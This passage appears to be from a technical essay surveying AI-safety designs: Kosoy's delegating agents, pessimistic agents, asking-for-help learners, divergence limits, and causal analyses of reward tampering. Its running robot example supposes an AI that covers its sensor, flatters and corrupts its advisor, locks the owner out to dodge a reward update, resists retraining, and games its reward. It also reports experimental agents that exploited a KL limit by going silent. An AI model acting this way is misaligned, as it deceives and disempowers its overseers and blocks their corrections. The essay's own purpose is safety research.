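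The word "never" in the definition causes the problem, because it makes an advisor's lapse as conclusive as a sound choice. Kosoy accepts that real people probably avoid most corruption but not all of it, and that real corruption comes in degrees. She calls the model extremely simplified on this point, but still progress.

### A world that isn't on the list

The agent can safely act alone only while it still has the true hypothesis. If it never had the true hypothesis, the remaining ones can all agree and still be wrong. Suppose no hypothesis allows for the toddler getting hold of the remote control, and in all of them the owner doesn't care where the remote lies. The robot will then leave the remote on the floor without asking.

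In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy argues that no realistic agent can count on having the true hypothesis, because it can only use hypotheses simple enough to compute with, and the real world contains other agents as complicated as itself. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him, and Bob predicts Alice the same way, the simulation never ends. Kosoy's main approach to this problem is *infra-Bayesianism*, in which a hypothesis can predict some features of the world and leave the others open. A robot might then be sure how doors work without having a view on the weather. The delegation theorems don't use such hypotheses.

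### Small mistakes that add up

The theorem for sane advisors also covers worlds in which the agent can't always get back to where it was, because the proof allows for traps. Michael Cohen, commenting on the theorem, had suspected that it didn't.

The restriction to finitely many states matters. In a separate note, Kosoy gives an example in which a sane advisor can't help. The agent has three actions, a, b and c, and earns nothing until it first takes c, which means "commit". If it commits in round τ, it earns rewards until round 2τ and nothing afterwards. The rate of reward is the fraction of rounds before τ in which it took the right action, which is a in one world and b in the other.

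The situation is like studying for an exam without knowing whether the subject is French or Latin. A tutor who knows the subject could still toss a coin each day to decide what the student studies, because a day on the wrong subject wastes only that day's work.

The same is true in Kosoy's example. With a horizon of 100 rounds, the best plan is to take the right action about 69 times and then commit, which is worth about 0.25. One wrong action loses only one round's reward, so an advisor can toss a coin between a and b every time and still count as sane, as long as she commits at the right moment. The agent can't learn which action is right from her choices, and there are no rewards to learn from. It finds out only when it commits, which is too late.

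Under the best plan, the advisor never commits before about round 69, whatever has happened so far, so the agent has to choose about 69 actions blindly. She would wait longer after a run of wrong actions, so the agent could get a hint from when she commits, but only after those rounds. If it takes action a in all of them and is wrong, it could get only about 0.09 of the possible 0.25, even if it then learned the truth. Whatever it does, its expected regret is at least about 0.08 in one of the two worlds. A longer horizon doesn't help, because the number of blind rounds grows in proportion.

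A world with finitely many states can't keep a count that grows without limit, but a household comes closer to doing so because people remember. If the owner's judgement gets slightly worse each time the robot flatters her, a single compliment does almost no harm, and a sane advisor needn't avoid it. But hundreds might leave her useless as an advisor. The theorem divides states into corrupt and uncorrupt, which doesn't fit this kind of gradual damage well.

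Kosoy considers also requiring the advisor to avoid small losses in the distant future, but thinks this may be too strict. She would rather extend the theory to incomplete descriptions of the world, perhaps by treating the unknown part as an opponent in a game.

### Leaks and shortcuts

In the model, the agent's thinking happens outside the world, and only its chosen actions affect the world. Researchers call this separation the *Cartesian boundary*. Kosoy treats anything that breaks it as the destruction of the agent. Destruction is irreversible, so it counts as a trap, and a sane advisor avoids it.

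This covers a robot that might throw its own computer down the stairs, but not one whose calculations directly affect the outside world. A program might exploit a bug in the operating system, or use the computer's memory chips to send radio signals, without ever choosing an action from its list. The agent delegates only actions, so nothing prompts it to consult its advisor before it calculates. *Homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer work on data it can't read, is a possible defence, but it is extremely slow.

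Computing power is a separate difficulty. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* says that the known efficient methods assume no action is irreversible. Without that assumption, even approximating the policy that does best on average across the hypotheses is NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast as the problem grows. This holds even when there are only a few hypotheses and all of them are deterministic. Kosoy's agent avoids part of the problem by planning for one hypothesis at a time, but it still has to check all the others before each action. A practical system would have to take shortcuts, which could cause it to skip the one hypothesis that would have made it ask its advisor.

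### Shah's objections

In 2019, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah asked Kosoy whether her work needed to focus on traps. He thought an AI was very unlikely to cause an irreversible catastrophe by accident, and he was much more worried about an AI that works against people on purpose.

Kosoy replied that most deliberate catastrophes also result from ignorance. An agent that hacks its reward channel does so on purpose, but only because it doesn't know which states are corrupt. Her other example is a hypothesis that contains a scheming agent. The hypothesis predicts everything correctly for a long time, then makes a false prediction designed to lure the real agent into an irreversible mistake. At that point the other hypotheses disagree, so the agent delegates, and the advisor's choice counts against the false hypothesis. The reply works if the agent is still considering the true hypothesis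 by then and the advisor doesn't fall for the same trick. The first condition holds unless the agent gave the true hypothesis too little probability to begin with, because two hypotheses that predict equally well keep the same relative probabilities.

Shah next asked whether the method solves reward hacking at all. The agent has a fixed reward function and can't learn a better one, so it seems safe only if the advisor never goes anywhere that hacking could occur. Kosoy agreed that the method deals with corruption by keeping the agent away from it, and saw nothing wrong with that. Kosoy asked whether an agent should explore a state in which someone has scrambled the advisor's brain to make her give high rewards, and Shah agreed that it shouldn't.

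So the method avoids reward hacking without removing its cause, which is enough when the robot can do its job without entering the corrupt state. It helps less with gaming, such as when the robot empties its bag onto the carpet to collect the same dirt again. If the designers don't count this as corruption, emptying the bag is the robot's best action according to its reward. An owner who never does it then doesn't meet the definition of a sane advisor, and the theorem no longer applies.

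Shah next objected that the agent needs the right hypotheses, and that finding them seems to be the main difficulty. Kosoy answered that any AI with general intelligence needs a very rich prior that favours simple explanations, and that safety needs nothing substantially different. She argued that an AI powerful enough to be dangerous must already model people, so modelling the advisor requires little more. Shah still thought that far more hypotheses would produce capable behaviour than behaviour that is both capable and safe. He also doubted that real systems would have an explicit prior. Kosoy said that this doesn't matter, because she defines an algorithm's prior as whichever probabilities give the best guarantee for it.

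Her reply makes it plausible that a capable agent could predict its advisor. But the guarantee also needs every hypothesis to connect what the advisor avoids with what is dangerous. An agent could predict perfectly that the advisor never opens a certain door, yet attribute this to habit rather than danger, so Shah's objection still partly holds.

He then imagined an AI rewarded for making paperclips. It builds a complicated gadget, and the advisor doesn't realise that the gadget is a self-replicating robot that will turn everything into paperclips. Kosoy replied that the advisor wouldn't build something weird and complicated that she doesn't understand, so the AI couldn't either.

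That is convincing if the advisor has to choose the whole gadget at once. But an agent can combine steps that the advisor might take separately, which is how Kosoy's agent finds a secret code that its advisor could never find alone. An owner might well tighten one bolt on a machine without knowing what it is for. The formal definition excludes this by assuming that none of the advisor's actions is ever disastrous, whether or not she knows what they do, and this is the assumption most likely to fail for a real person.

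Finally, Shah asked whether delegation is just a more efficient way of having a human review every action. Kosoy said that the current version more or less is, but that the review is conservative. An ordinary reviewer approves any plan she finds no fault with, whereas a delegating agent acts only if it thinks the advisor might take the action herself. This difference would matter for the gadget, because a human could much more easily miss the danger than decide to build the gadget. Kosoy expects a later version to limit how far the agent can depart from the advisor's behaviour, so that it acts as the advisor would at her best. Shah said that this made sense.

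### Explaining the plan in a diary

Another critic asked how a person could remain a good advisor while working with an AI, since judging which actions are catastrophic might require understanding much of what the AI knows about the world. Kosoy took the problem to be that the AI's reasoning is hidden. Even if the AI acted exactly as the advisor would have, the advisor wouldn't see its reasons and so might not be able to take over partway through.

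The critic said that the AI also changes the advisor's surroundings. If it has begun to build a nuclear reactor and she doesn't understand reactors, her next action may be a disaster, even though her actions were safe before the project started.

Kosoy's solution is a written diary, which works in four steps:

1. The advisor writes down her reasoning before she acts on any complicated plan.
2. The agent learns that she never acts on such a plan without an explanation in the diary.
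3. To carry out a complicated plan, the agent therefore has to write an explanation first, and the explanation has to convince her.
4. Writing is an action like any other, so the agent can write only what she might have written.

The last step gives some protection against manipulation, because the agent can't use a strange string of words that no person would come up with. The critic thought all this amounted to asking for transparency. Kosoy agreed that one could call it that, but said the transparency follows from delegation and a mild assumption, so designers don't have to add it with a separate technique.

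The assumption might not be so mild. Kosoy suggests building into the agent's prior that the diary is "cheap talk", meaning that writing in it has no side effects on the world. But the diary is useful only because the advisor reads it and acts on it. If reading can corrupt her, writing an entry is as dangerous as any other action.

She also admits that the diary doesn't stop one-sided argument. Suppose the robot wants to cover its sensor, and the owner could think of ten considerations in favour and ten against. The robot can write down the ten in favour and leave out the rest. If the owner normally wrote points for and against with equal probability, ten in a row in favour would come up about once in 1,000 times. The rule still allows them all, because it excludes only what the owner would never write, and she might have written each of those lines herself.

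### Assuming that one side is honest

To deal with this, Kosoy applied *debate*, in which two AIs argue opposite sides of a question and a person judges, to a setting she calls learning by teaching. The AI gives a person advice and watches what the person does with it, without receiving any reward. If the person's behaviour changes permanently, the AI infers that the advice was useful. Delegation limits the advice to what a human might say, but humans can also manipulate each other into lasting changes with ordinary sentences, as a persistent salesman can.

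Each version of the approach makes a different assumption about when people choose well:

| Setting | When the person is assumed to act almost optimally |
|---|---|
| Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning | Always |
| Learning by teaching | When she receives the best advice |
| Learning by teaching with debate | When she hears two sides, at least one of which gives the best advice |

Only the third assumption covers a person who is also hearing bad advice. The designers put this assumption into a single AI's prior, so no second AI or actual debate is needed. The AI can then infer that showing the person both sides would lead to a good decision. It would do something else only if it expected a better result under the same assumption.

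Kosoy compares this with *interactive proofs* in computer science, where a checker must never accept a false claim, however dishonest the party trying to prove it. In a debate, the checker has to reach the right answer only if at least one side is honest. Debate is still powerful. For example, if two debaters disagree about who wins a complicated board game from a given position, they can play it out, and the judge only has to see who wins.

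The owner has no such final position to look at when she decides whether to cover the sensor. She has to weigh the arguments, and a skilled dishonest debater may be more persuasive than an honest one. Kosoy offered the idea as a research direction, not a theorem. It replaces the assumption that a person is never misled with the assumption that she isn't misled once she has heard the honest side, which experiments could test.

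### Asking for a forecast

In March 2021, Kosoy proposed a protocol that no longer needs an advisor who always avoids traps. It aims for what she calls the Hippocratic principle, that the AI shouldn't make failure more likely than if the person worked alone. The AI and the person share a keyboard, and at each step one of them acts. The person also keeps reporting a *timeline*, which gives the chances that they would have succeeded or failed after an hour, a day or a month without further help.

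The AI watches her and learns what she tends to do and how her forecasts change afterwards. It might notice that a certain step usually makes her more optimistic an hour later, and that she takes it too rarely. It then considers several things she might do in the next hour and picks the one it expects to lead to the best later forecast.

Suppose the advisor correctly says she has a 1 per cent chance of failing within the hour. If the AI draws five samples from what she might do and picks one, the chance of failure is at most about 5 per cent, even if it always picks the worst. The AI takes over only if the expected benefit outweighs the extra risk. For example, if she has a 60 per cent chance of eventual success alone, and the AI's choice would raise that to 70 per cent provided nothing goes wrong in the hour, her overall chance of success is at least 0.95 × 0.7, or about 67 per cent. After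 an hour, the process starts again.

The person may now make fatal mistakes, as long as her forecasts are accurate. This is less demanding than perfect caution, but still demanding. If the true risk is 10 per cent when she reports 1 per cent, five samples could raise it to 41 per cent. There is also a new incentive for corruption, because an AI that made her falsely optimistic would score well. The sampling limits this, because anything that would happen to her with some probability in an hour alone is at most five times as likely with the AI's help.

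One commenter worried that repeating the selection many times could produce a plan no human would follow, even if each choice looked human. Kosoy answered that the AI relies on the person's own estimates of how things will turn out, which resolves the worry only as long as those estimates are honest.

### Imitating only the past

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes a more radical proposal called *physicalist superimitation*. The person no longer steers or reports. Instead, the AI works out what she wants and pursues it more effectively than she could:

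1. For each hypothesis about the universe, it finds all the agents in that universe.
2. It identifies the one that is its user, and discards the hypothesis if there is no such agent or more than one.
3. It infers what that user wants.
4. It chooses the policy that best achieves this on average across the hypotheses.

The AI identifies the user by cause and effect. If it starts up in a room where a person reads its screen and a camera films her, no other agent has such close and immediate contact with it. Kosoy warns that the designers would have to make sure no other agent is in the room.

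Superimitation also uses cause and effect to identify when the AI first began to influence the user. The AI imitates only the user as she was before that moment, so it has no incentive to change her. The delegation theorems rely on an assumption about the owner to keep the robot from wearing her down and spoiling its source of information. Under superimitation, the robot would gain nothing by making her content with dirty floors, because it would still be working for the owner as she was when she wanted them clean.

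But it could still deceive her as a means to an end. If the earlier owner cared only about clean floors, the robot's standards would allow it to trick her into leaving the house so that it can mop. The protection therefore depends on the AI correctly inferring how much she minds being deceived. Kosoy doesn't plan to fall back on *corrigibility*, an AI's willingness to accept correction. She considers it unnatural and hard to formalise, though she thinks some weak versions, such as the Hippocratic principle, may be feasible.

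Superimitation remains an informal sketch. It needs a mathematical test for what counts as an agent and a way to read an agent's goals from its behaviour. Kosoy conjectured that an ideal agent's behaviour determines its goals almost completely, but later noted that this is false as stated, though other versions might hold. The underlying theory also couldn't represent a preference against running certain computations, such as a simulation of someone suffering. In a later review, she called this by far the biggest issue with the framework and reported a proposed solution.

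The papers Kosoy announced in 2025 are about the general theory of learning, not corrupted advisors. In an undated funding proposal, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, she still describes superimitation as "one candidate approach". She also hopes that a theory of agents that reason about their own thinking will explain how to navigate traps. The proposal doesn't discuss how an advisor might be corrupted, so the rule of imitating only the user's past is the latest of these answers to manipulation.

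## How do other designs that ask for help handle corruption?

In Kosoy's delegating agents, the advisor can become corrupt and may then do anything. Three other lines of work also have an agent ask a person for help or stay close to that person's behaviour, but none has a separate category for corrupt states. In each, the advisor follows one policy throughout, and the agent is only as safe as that policy. The designs differ in how well they protect against reward tampering.

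### Planning for the worst credible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that judges each plan by how badly it might turn out. The agent has a prior over a list of world models, which may be infinite, and what happens next in a model may depend on the whole past. In each round the agent does the following:

1. It ranks the models by their current probability and keeps the top ones until they hold more than a share β of the total, such as 99 per cent.
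2. For each plan, it finds the lowest value that any of these models predicts.
3. It chooses the plan whose lowest value is highest.

Before acting, the agent decides whether to let the advisor, here called a mentor, choose instead. It randomly draws one world model and one model of the mentor according to their current probabilities, then calculates how much reward the mentor would collect in that world. The mentor chooses the action if this reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if every plan has a worst-case value of 0.

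The agent avoids novelty, so the advisor does most of the exploring for it. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually earns at least as much reward as the advisor's, and that the probability of deferring to her goes to zero. The proof requires the agent's lists of models to include the true world and the advisor's true policy, but the lists and the number of states can be infinite. The drawbacks of this generality are that the results give no rate of learning and that no computer could run the agent with a rich list of models.

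### Events that have never happened

The main safety result is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't cause an event that has never happened before.

The proof gives the true world model a doomsday twin, which makes the same predictions until the event happens and then predicts a reward of 0 forever. No observation before the event can change the two models' relative probability. If β is high enough to keep the twin among the credible models, any action that causes the event has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent picks another action or defers.

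Let w be the prior probability of the true model, and c the twin's prior probability divided by w. The probability that the agent ever breaks the precedent by itself is at most

(1 − β)/(c·w).

With w = 0.1 and c = 0.01, a β of 99 per cent gives a useless bound of 10, while a β of 99.999 per cent gives one of 1 per cent. Designers can improve the bound by having the advisor control the robot for a while first, so that the true model gains probability.

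Tampering can be such an event. If nobody has ever covered the sensor, the twin predicts that covering it will bring a reward of 0 forever. Other models may predict a reading of 1, but the robot plans by the lowest prediction. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it, as long as the robot's class of world models includes the twin. The first remark likely to spoil the owner's judgement could also be such an event.

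Pessimism also changes the experiment with the magic box and the camera. An ordinary far-sighted agent may hold up the card just to find out whether it works. Suppose a pessimistic agent has a horizon of 100 rounds and finds both the box and camera hypotheses credible. It can count on 0.6 if it leaves the card alone, but its worst case is 0.594 if it tries the card for one round, so it never does. Cohen and Hutter give a similar informal argument, and warn that people should demand more rigour from reassuring arguments than from worrying ones.

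The protection depends on the advisor never corrupting the signal herself. Suppose the owner covers the sensor for a minute while she is painting. The reading of 1 disproves the twin, and the robot now has evidence that covering the sensor produces a reward of 1. The model contains only the observed reward, so nothing in it marks that reading as false. Kosoy's agent, by contrast, plans as if a corrupt state were worth 0, whatever the sensor reads there.

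Almost anything is also unprecedented under some description, such as mopping the kitchen on the first Tuesday after the owner buys a kettle. The twins for such contrived events have very low probabilities, so a moderate β excludes them. A higher β protects against more complicated kinds of tampering, but it also makes more of the robot's ordinary work look dangerous.

An example that Cohen and Hutter use for another purpose shows a gap in the protection against gradual corruption. The advisor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin, and the agent earns 1 for heads and 0.5 for tails. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, so it outperforms her. If the advisor chose alone, an observer would probably never become 99 per cent sure that the choices don't come from a fair coin. With the agent, the observer is certain to become that sure at some point, however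 high β is.

The precedent theorem still holds, because the advisor may cause the event herself. When β is very high, she almost certainly takes the last step, by tossing heads in a round when the agent has deferred to her. Corruption could happen in the same way. The robot might flatter the owner a little every day, never make the remark that spoils her judgement, and leave that last step to her. The theorem therefore protects the household only if the owner can be trusted in every situation the robot might bring about.

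### Borrowing an answer from a similar situation

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut et al., ICML 2025) goes further and hides the reward from the agent. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding it in every round. The payoffs are hidden because in real life people see whether a crash happened, not how likely it was. The agent learns only from the advisor's answers, so it gains nothing by covering a sensor, and those answers are the only part of the signal left to corrupt.

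The agent's total extra risk of catastrophe, compared with the advisor's own, has to go to zero as the number of rounds grows. This goal is stricter than in most learning theory. It is needed because an average extra risk of 0.001 a round would amount to about 1,000 catastrophes over a million rounds.

To learn without asking about every state, the agent relies on *local generalization*. If the advisor recommended an action in state s′, then taking it in state s changes the probability of safety, compared with her own choice in s, by at most

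L × (distance between s and s′).

Suppose states differ only in the robot's distance from the top of the stairs, and L is 0.01 per metre. If the owner said mopping was safe one metre away, following that answer at 95 centimetres adds a risk of at most 0.0005.

Plaut and colleagues give a medical example in which a 3-millimetre spot on an X-ray and a 3.1-millimetre spot usually carry similar risks. If the risk jumps at exactly 3 millimetres, a distance measure based on size alone violates the assumption, and a good measure would treat the two spots as very different. The agent doesn't need to know L, but it must be able to tell how far a state is from those it has asked about.

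Their method has three steps:

1. A standard learning algorithm guesses what the advisor would do. It learns from questions that the agent asks at random times.
2. The agent checks whether she has recommended the same action in a sufficiently similar state.
3. If she has, the agent takes the action. If not, it asks her.

The first step makes mistakes rare, and the second limits the harm each one can do. Suppose there are a million rounds, each state is described by a single number, and L = 1. If we ignore constants and logarithms, an agent that asks roughly 32,000 random questions makes about 32 wrong guesses. Any of these could be catastrophic without the similarity check, but the agent borrows answers only from states within a distance of 0.001, so together they add a risk of about 0.03.

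The 2024 version of *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* bounds the extra risk over T rounds by about T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions by about T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where n is how many numbers describe a state. The later analysis by Plaut and colleagues gives T^(−1/(2n+2)) and T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so its bound on risk is slightly higher but its bound on questions is lower. The table shows both sets of bounds for a million rounds, again without constants and logarithms.

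| Numbers per state | Analysis | Total extra risk | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2024 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 1 | Later | 0.03 | 32,000 |
| 10 | 2024 | 0.52 | 720,000 |
| 10 | Later | 0.53 | 530,000 |

Both results also need the known class of policies to be sufficiently simple, because similarity alone isn't enough. Suppose a line has 10,000 sections, and a coin toss decides which of two actions is right in each. A wrong action adds a risk that is zero at the edges of a section and highest in the middle. An agent that asks 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. With L = 1, a wrong guess adds an average risk of 0.000025, but over a million rounds the probability of avoiding a catastrophe falls to about 1 in 77,000.

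The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could also earn a high reward in a world with irreversible actions. The extension by Plaut and colleagues, published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026, shows that the same algorithm can achieve this. The agent never sees the payoffs, so its behaviour can't depend on them, and one run satisfies the bound for every payoff function that meets the assumptions. In their proof, Plaut and colleagues can therefore choose payoffs afterwards that represent the chances of moving from one state to another. An agent that does well on all of these payoffs tends to end up in the same kinds of state as the advisor.

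Both papers assume a reliable advisor. Her policy is a fixed rule from states to actions, and the agent aims to copy her answer. If the state records that the robot has worn its owner down, the rule may give the answer a worn-down owner would give, and the robot will follow it.

The extension offers some indirect protection, because its regret compares the agent with an advisor who acts alone from the start. If she would never have worn herself down, a robot that wears her down counts as doing worse. But local generalization can fail here, because a rested owner and a worn-down one may look almost the same to the robot and give opposite answers, like the two spots on the X-ray.

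### Limiting how far the agent departs from the advisor

Kosoy hoped to handle gradual corruption by limiting how far the agent's overall behaviour can differ from the advisor's. If the owner's judgement worsens only slowly when she runs the household herself, it should also worsen slowly under any policy close enough to hers. She would no longer have to avoid every harmful step, and the theory would no longer require a sharp line between corrupt and uncorrupt states.

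The limit applies to the distance between the agent's behavior and the advisor's. For each state, the share of time the agent spends there is divided by the advisor's share, with later rounds counting less. The distance is the logarithm of the largest ratio, called the *Rényi divergence of infinite order*. If no ratio exceeds 5, any harm that depends on the time spent in each state is at most five times what it would be under the advisor. The agent can't enter a state the advisor never enters, because the ratio there would be infinite.

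Kosoy's *quantilal control* uses this measure to extend quantilising, which picks at random among good options, to a whole Markov decision process. Each state carries an unknown penalty, and all the agent knows is that the penalties average at most 1 under a reference policy such as the advisor's. The worst possible penalty falls entirely on the state that the agent overuses most. The agent therefore maximises

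average observed reward − η × largest ratio,

where η says how seriously to take the penalty. Kosoy suggests setting η to the average amount by which the observed reward overstates the true reward under the reference policy.

Suppose the owner can uncover the sensor, and it is covered 1 per cent of the time when she controls the robot. While it is covered, the observed reward is 1 and the true reward is 0, so η is 0.01. Each extra percentage point of covered time adds 0.004 to the robot's average observed reward, but it also raises the largest ratio by 1, which adds 0.01 to the penalty. The robot therefore covers the sensor exactly as often as she does. If η were below 0.004, it would keep the sensor covered all the time.

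Kosoy proves that, with the usual discounting, the agent can choose its best action from the current state alone, and that an algorithm can find such a policy in polynomial time. But these results assume a known world with finitely many states and a known reference policy. She planned to combine them with delegation, so that the agent would learn the advisor's policy. The regret would then include a term for how often the advisor falls into traps, and it would compare the agent with the best policy under the limit instead of the best policy overall. This would cover gradual corruption, but she described it as future work.

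### When the reference is an imitation

AI developers already use a similar limit when they train language models on human ratings. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most implementations as of 2026 subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the model moves away from a reference model. This distance is the *KL divergence*. To calculate it, developers divide the new model's probability for a response by the reference model's, take the logarithm, and average the result over the responses the new model writes. If the new model always gives a response that had a 1 in 22,000 chance under the reference model, the KL divergence is about 10 *nats*, the unit for natural logarithms.

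The reference is usually a model trained to imitate people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that keeping an agent close to the imitator may not keep it close to the people. Suppose the owner would never cover the sensor, but the imitator has too little data on her to rule this out and gives it a probability of 0.5 per cent. A robot that matches the imitator, covering the sensor 0.5 per cent of the time, has a divergence of 0 from the imitator but an infinite divergence from the owner.

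Their theorem shows how an agent can exploit this uncertainty. It assumes an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the person and favours those with short programs. The argument has four steps:

1. Take any hypothesis about how the person behaves. Give it a twin that behaves identically until some unprecedented event, and then pursues as much reward as possible.
2. The twin's program is longer by some number of bits, Δ. Describing a simple event and the instruction "find a plan with a high reward" doesn't take many.
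3. The two hypotheses predict the same behaviour until the event, so no past data can tell them apart. The reward-seeking twins keep a share of about 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's probability.
4. After the event, an agent can switch to the twins' policy at a total cost of about Δ bits of divergence, even if the person would never act that way.

The same kind of twin, a hypothesis that nobody could refute, protected the pessimistic agent by keeping it away from new events. In this design, the twin allows the agent to misbehave after a new event.

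More training data helps very little, because it can rule out a twin only if it includes that twin's event, and the agent can wait for another event. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

One experiment tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model from 2023. The agent wrote a teacher's side of a conversation, and plain Mixtral wrote the student's. The agent earned more reward when a separate program rated the student's replies as more positive. Each conversation had a total divergence budget of 10 or 20 nats.

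The agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student scored a neutral 0.5, and once both sides were silent, staying silent used almost none of the budget. In transcript comparisons, GPT-3.5 picked the original model over the 10-nat agents in 85 per cent of cases and over the 20-nat agents in 89 per cent. Silence was at least as common in longer conversations with the same total budget. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence, so they infer that the agents were further than 10 nats from human behaviour.

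The experiment supports the claim that an agent can easily push an imitator into simple behaviour that people wouldn't show. It doesn't confirm that high-reward policies are simple in general, since silence is simple for other reasons. The agents also gamed their reward without tampering with the program that computed it.

The theorem is about the average logarithm of the ratio. Kosoy's measure uses the largest ratio, which can be much higher, but the same construction limits it too. The twins hold a share of about 2^(−Δ) of the imitator, so no course of action can be more than about 2^Δ times as likely under the twins' policy as under the imitator. Switching to Kosoy's measure would therefore not solve the problem if the reference is a learned imitator of this kind. The version of quantilal control that Kosoy proved isn't affected, because it compares the agent with the reference policy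 itself. The problem would affect the version she planned, in which the agent has to learn that policy.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, from earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any credible hypothesis about the person assigns to it, and asks for help with the remaining probability. Suppose that under three credible hypotheses, the owner covers the sensor with probability 0, 0.2 and 0.3, and otherwise cleans. The imitator never covers the sensor, cleans with probability 0.7, and asks the owner for help with probability 0.3.

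If the true hypothesis is among the credible ones, this imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. Any limit on the agent's distance from the imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit on its distance from the person, whether distance is measured by the largest ratio or the average. Kosoy's delegating agent is similarly cautious because it takes an action on its own only if the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis the agent still holds.

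Nobody knows how to build a practical version of the cautious imitator. The guarantee also assumes that the person providing the examples can be trusted to avoid the outcomes it is meant to prevent. If the agent corrupts her and she starts covering the sensor, a perfect imitator will learn to do the same.

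## Can an agent's objective make tampering worthless to it?

The designs described so far rely on an advisor's caution to keep an agent out of corrupt states. Other designs change what the agent maximises, so that it gains nothing from a corrupt state even when it can reach the sensor and nobody is watching.

### Finding an incentive in a diagram

In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues use *causal influence diagrams* to look for such gains. A square stands for a decision, a diamond for the reward the agent maximises, and a circle for anything else in the world. Solid arrows run from causes to effects, and dotted arrows run to a decision from what the agent knows when making it.

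A small diagram for the cleaning robot has a square for its action, one circle for the floor, another for the program that computes its reward, and a diamond for the reward. The solid arrows form two paths:

- action → floor → reward
- action → scoring program → reward

The designers want the robot to earn its reward by cleaning the floor. But it can also get reward by tampering with the scoring program, because the program runs on a computer that the robot can reach.

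An agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause something if it can cause it and doing so raises its observed reward. In a causal diagram, the first condition requires a path of arrows from the agent's action to that thing, and the second requires a path from that thing to the reward. If no path runs from the action through the program to the reward, the robot can't gain by altering the program, however clever it is. A path shows only that the robot might gain by tampering. For example, if the program already gives full reward in every state, the path exists but tampering gains the robot nothing.

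Some paths reach the reward only through the agent's own later actions. The robot may switch on a lamp because it cleans better when it can see the dirt, although the light itself earns no reward. When every path from the lamp to the reward has this form, the robot's only reason to touch the lamp is to get information.

Each missing arrow is an assumption about the world, so a designer who forgets an arrow can "prove" that a real incentive doesn't exist.

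### Judging the future by today's reward function

Jürgen Schmidhuber encountered the problem in 2007 while designing agents that could rewrite all their own code, including their reward function. In his solution, the agent predicts the outcome of each plan and scores that outcome with its current reward function. Everitt and colleagues call this *current-reward-function optimisation*.

Suppose the robot could install a program that always returns 1, and would then stop cleaning. An ordinary agent values this plan at 1. A current-reward-function agent scores the resulting dirty floor with today's program and gets 0, while cleaning scores 0.6, so this agent cleans.

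The side effect appears when today's program contains a mistake. Suppose it rewards each gram of dirt collected, and the robot scores 0.9 a round by emptying its bag and collecting the same dirt again. The owner is about to install an update that rewards clean floors. The robot would then clean properly, which scores only 0.3 under today's program. A robot that takes this into account has a reason to lock the owner out.

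Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that ignores the update's effect on its later behaviour and plans as if it will keep following its current program, whatever the owner installs.

| How the robot plans | Value of dodging the update | Value of accepting it |
|---|---|---|
| Considers how the update will change its behaviour | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Ignores how the update will change its behaviour | 0.9 | 0.9 |

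The robot that ignores the change will accept the update if avoiding it takes any effort, but it has no reason to help the update happen. If the owner's laptop stands between the robot and a pile of dirt, this calculation gives the robot no reason to avoid damaging the laptop.

In a small grid world, the intended task is to push diamonds to a goal area, but the agent's reward function wrongly rewards rocks. Stepping on the user's square corrects the reward function, and stepping on certain other squares flips the sign of the reward for rocks or diamonds. An optimal ordinary agent sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything. An agent that takes the user's correction into account avoids the user and collects rocks. An agent that ignores the correction steps on the user's square because it is in the way, and ends up collecting diamonds.

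The distinction comes from an earlier report. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, separated predictions about what happens if an agent adopts a policy now, and something may later alter it, from predictions that assume the policy stays in force forever. The work on reward tampering replaced that report and added the conditions under which each design is safe:

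- The reward function must be private, so that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other machines can read it, the agent may rewrite it to look more cooperative.
- The reward must depend on the state of the world and not on which reward function is installed later.
- For the agent that considers updates, the reward function must also carry no information about what will happen next. Otherwise the agent may alter it just to learn from the user's reaction.

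The better design depends on whether accidental changes or blocked corrections are the greater danger. Designers may also choose one unintentionally. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning tends to ignore such changes, while some versions of SARSA, which learns the value of the actions it will actually take, tend to consider them.

All of this applies to an agent that maximises the objective its designers wrote down. Everitt and colleagues leave aside the possibility that training produces one with a different goal.

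### Rewarding what the agent believes

Scoring the future with today's program doesn't help when a robot covers its sensor, because the scoring program is intact but receives false information. It would still read "no dirt" and return 1.

One possible fix is to base the reward on the agent's whole history of actions and observations, which would include the robot reaching for the cover just before the dirt disappeared. If some fixed rule of behaviour reliably does the job, a reward function that gives reward only while the agent follows that rule would prevent this kind of tampering. But a designer who already had such a rule could program the agent to follow it directly.

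The other repair develops Hibbard's answer to the delusion box. The reward function scores the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. After covering the sensor, the robot still expects to find dirt if it takes the cover off, so it still believes the floor is dirty and its reward stays low.

This requires a reward function that interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. Suppose an agent is 90 per cent sure that the floor is clean and stores this as the pair (0.9, 0.1). After further training, it might store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9), and the old reward function would then treat a clean floor as a dirty one. An agent that foresees this may resist further training to preserve how it stores beliefs now. As with updates to the reward function, designers can avoid this resistance by having the agent plan as if its present model will stay in use.

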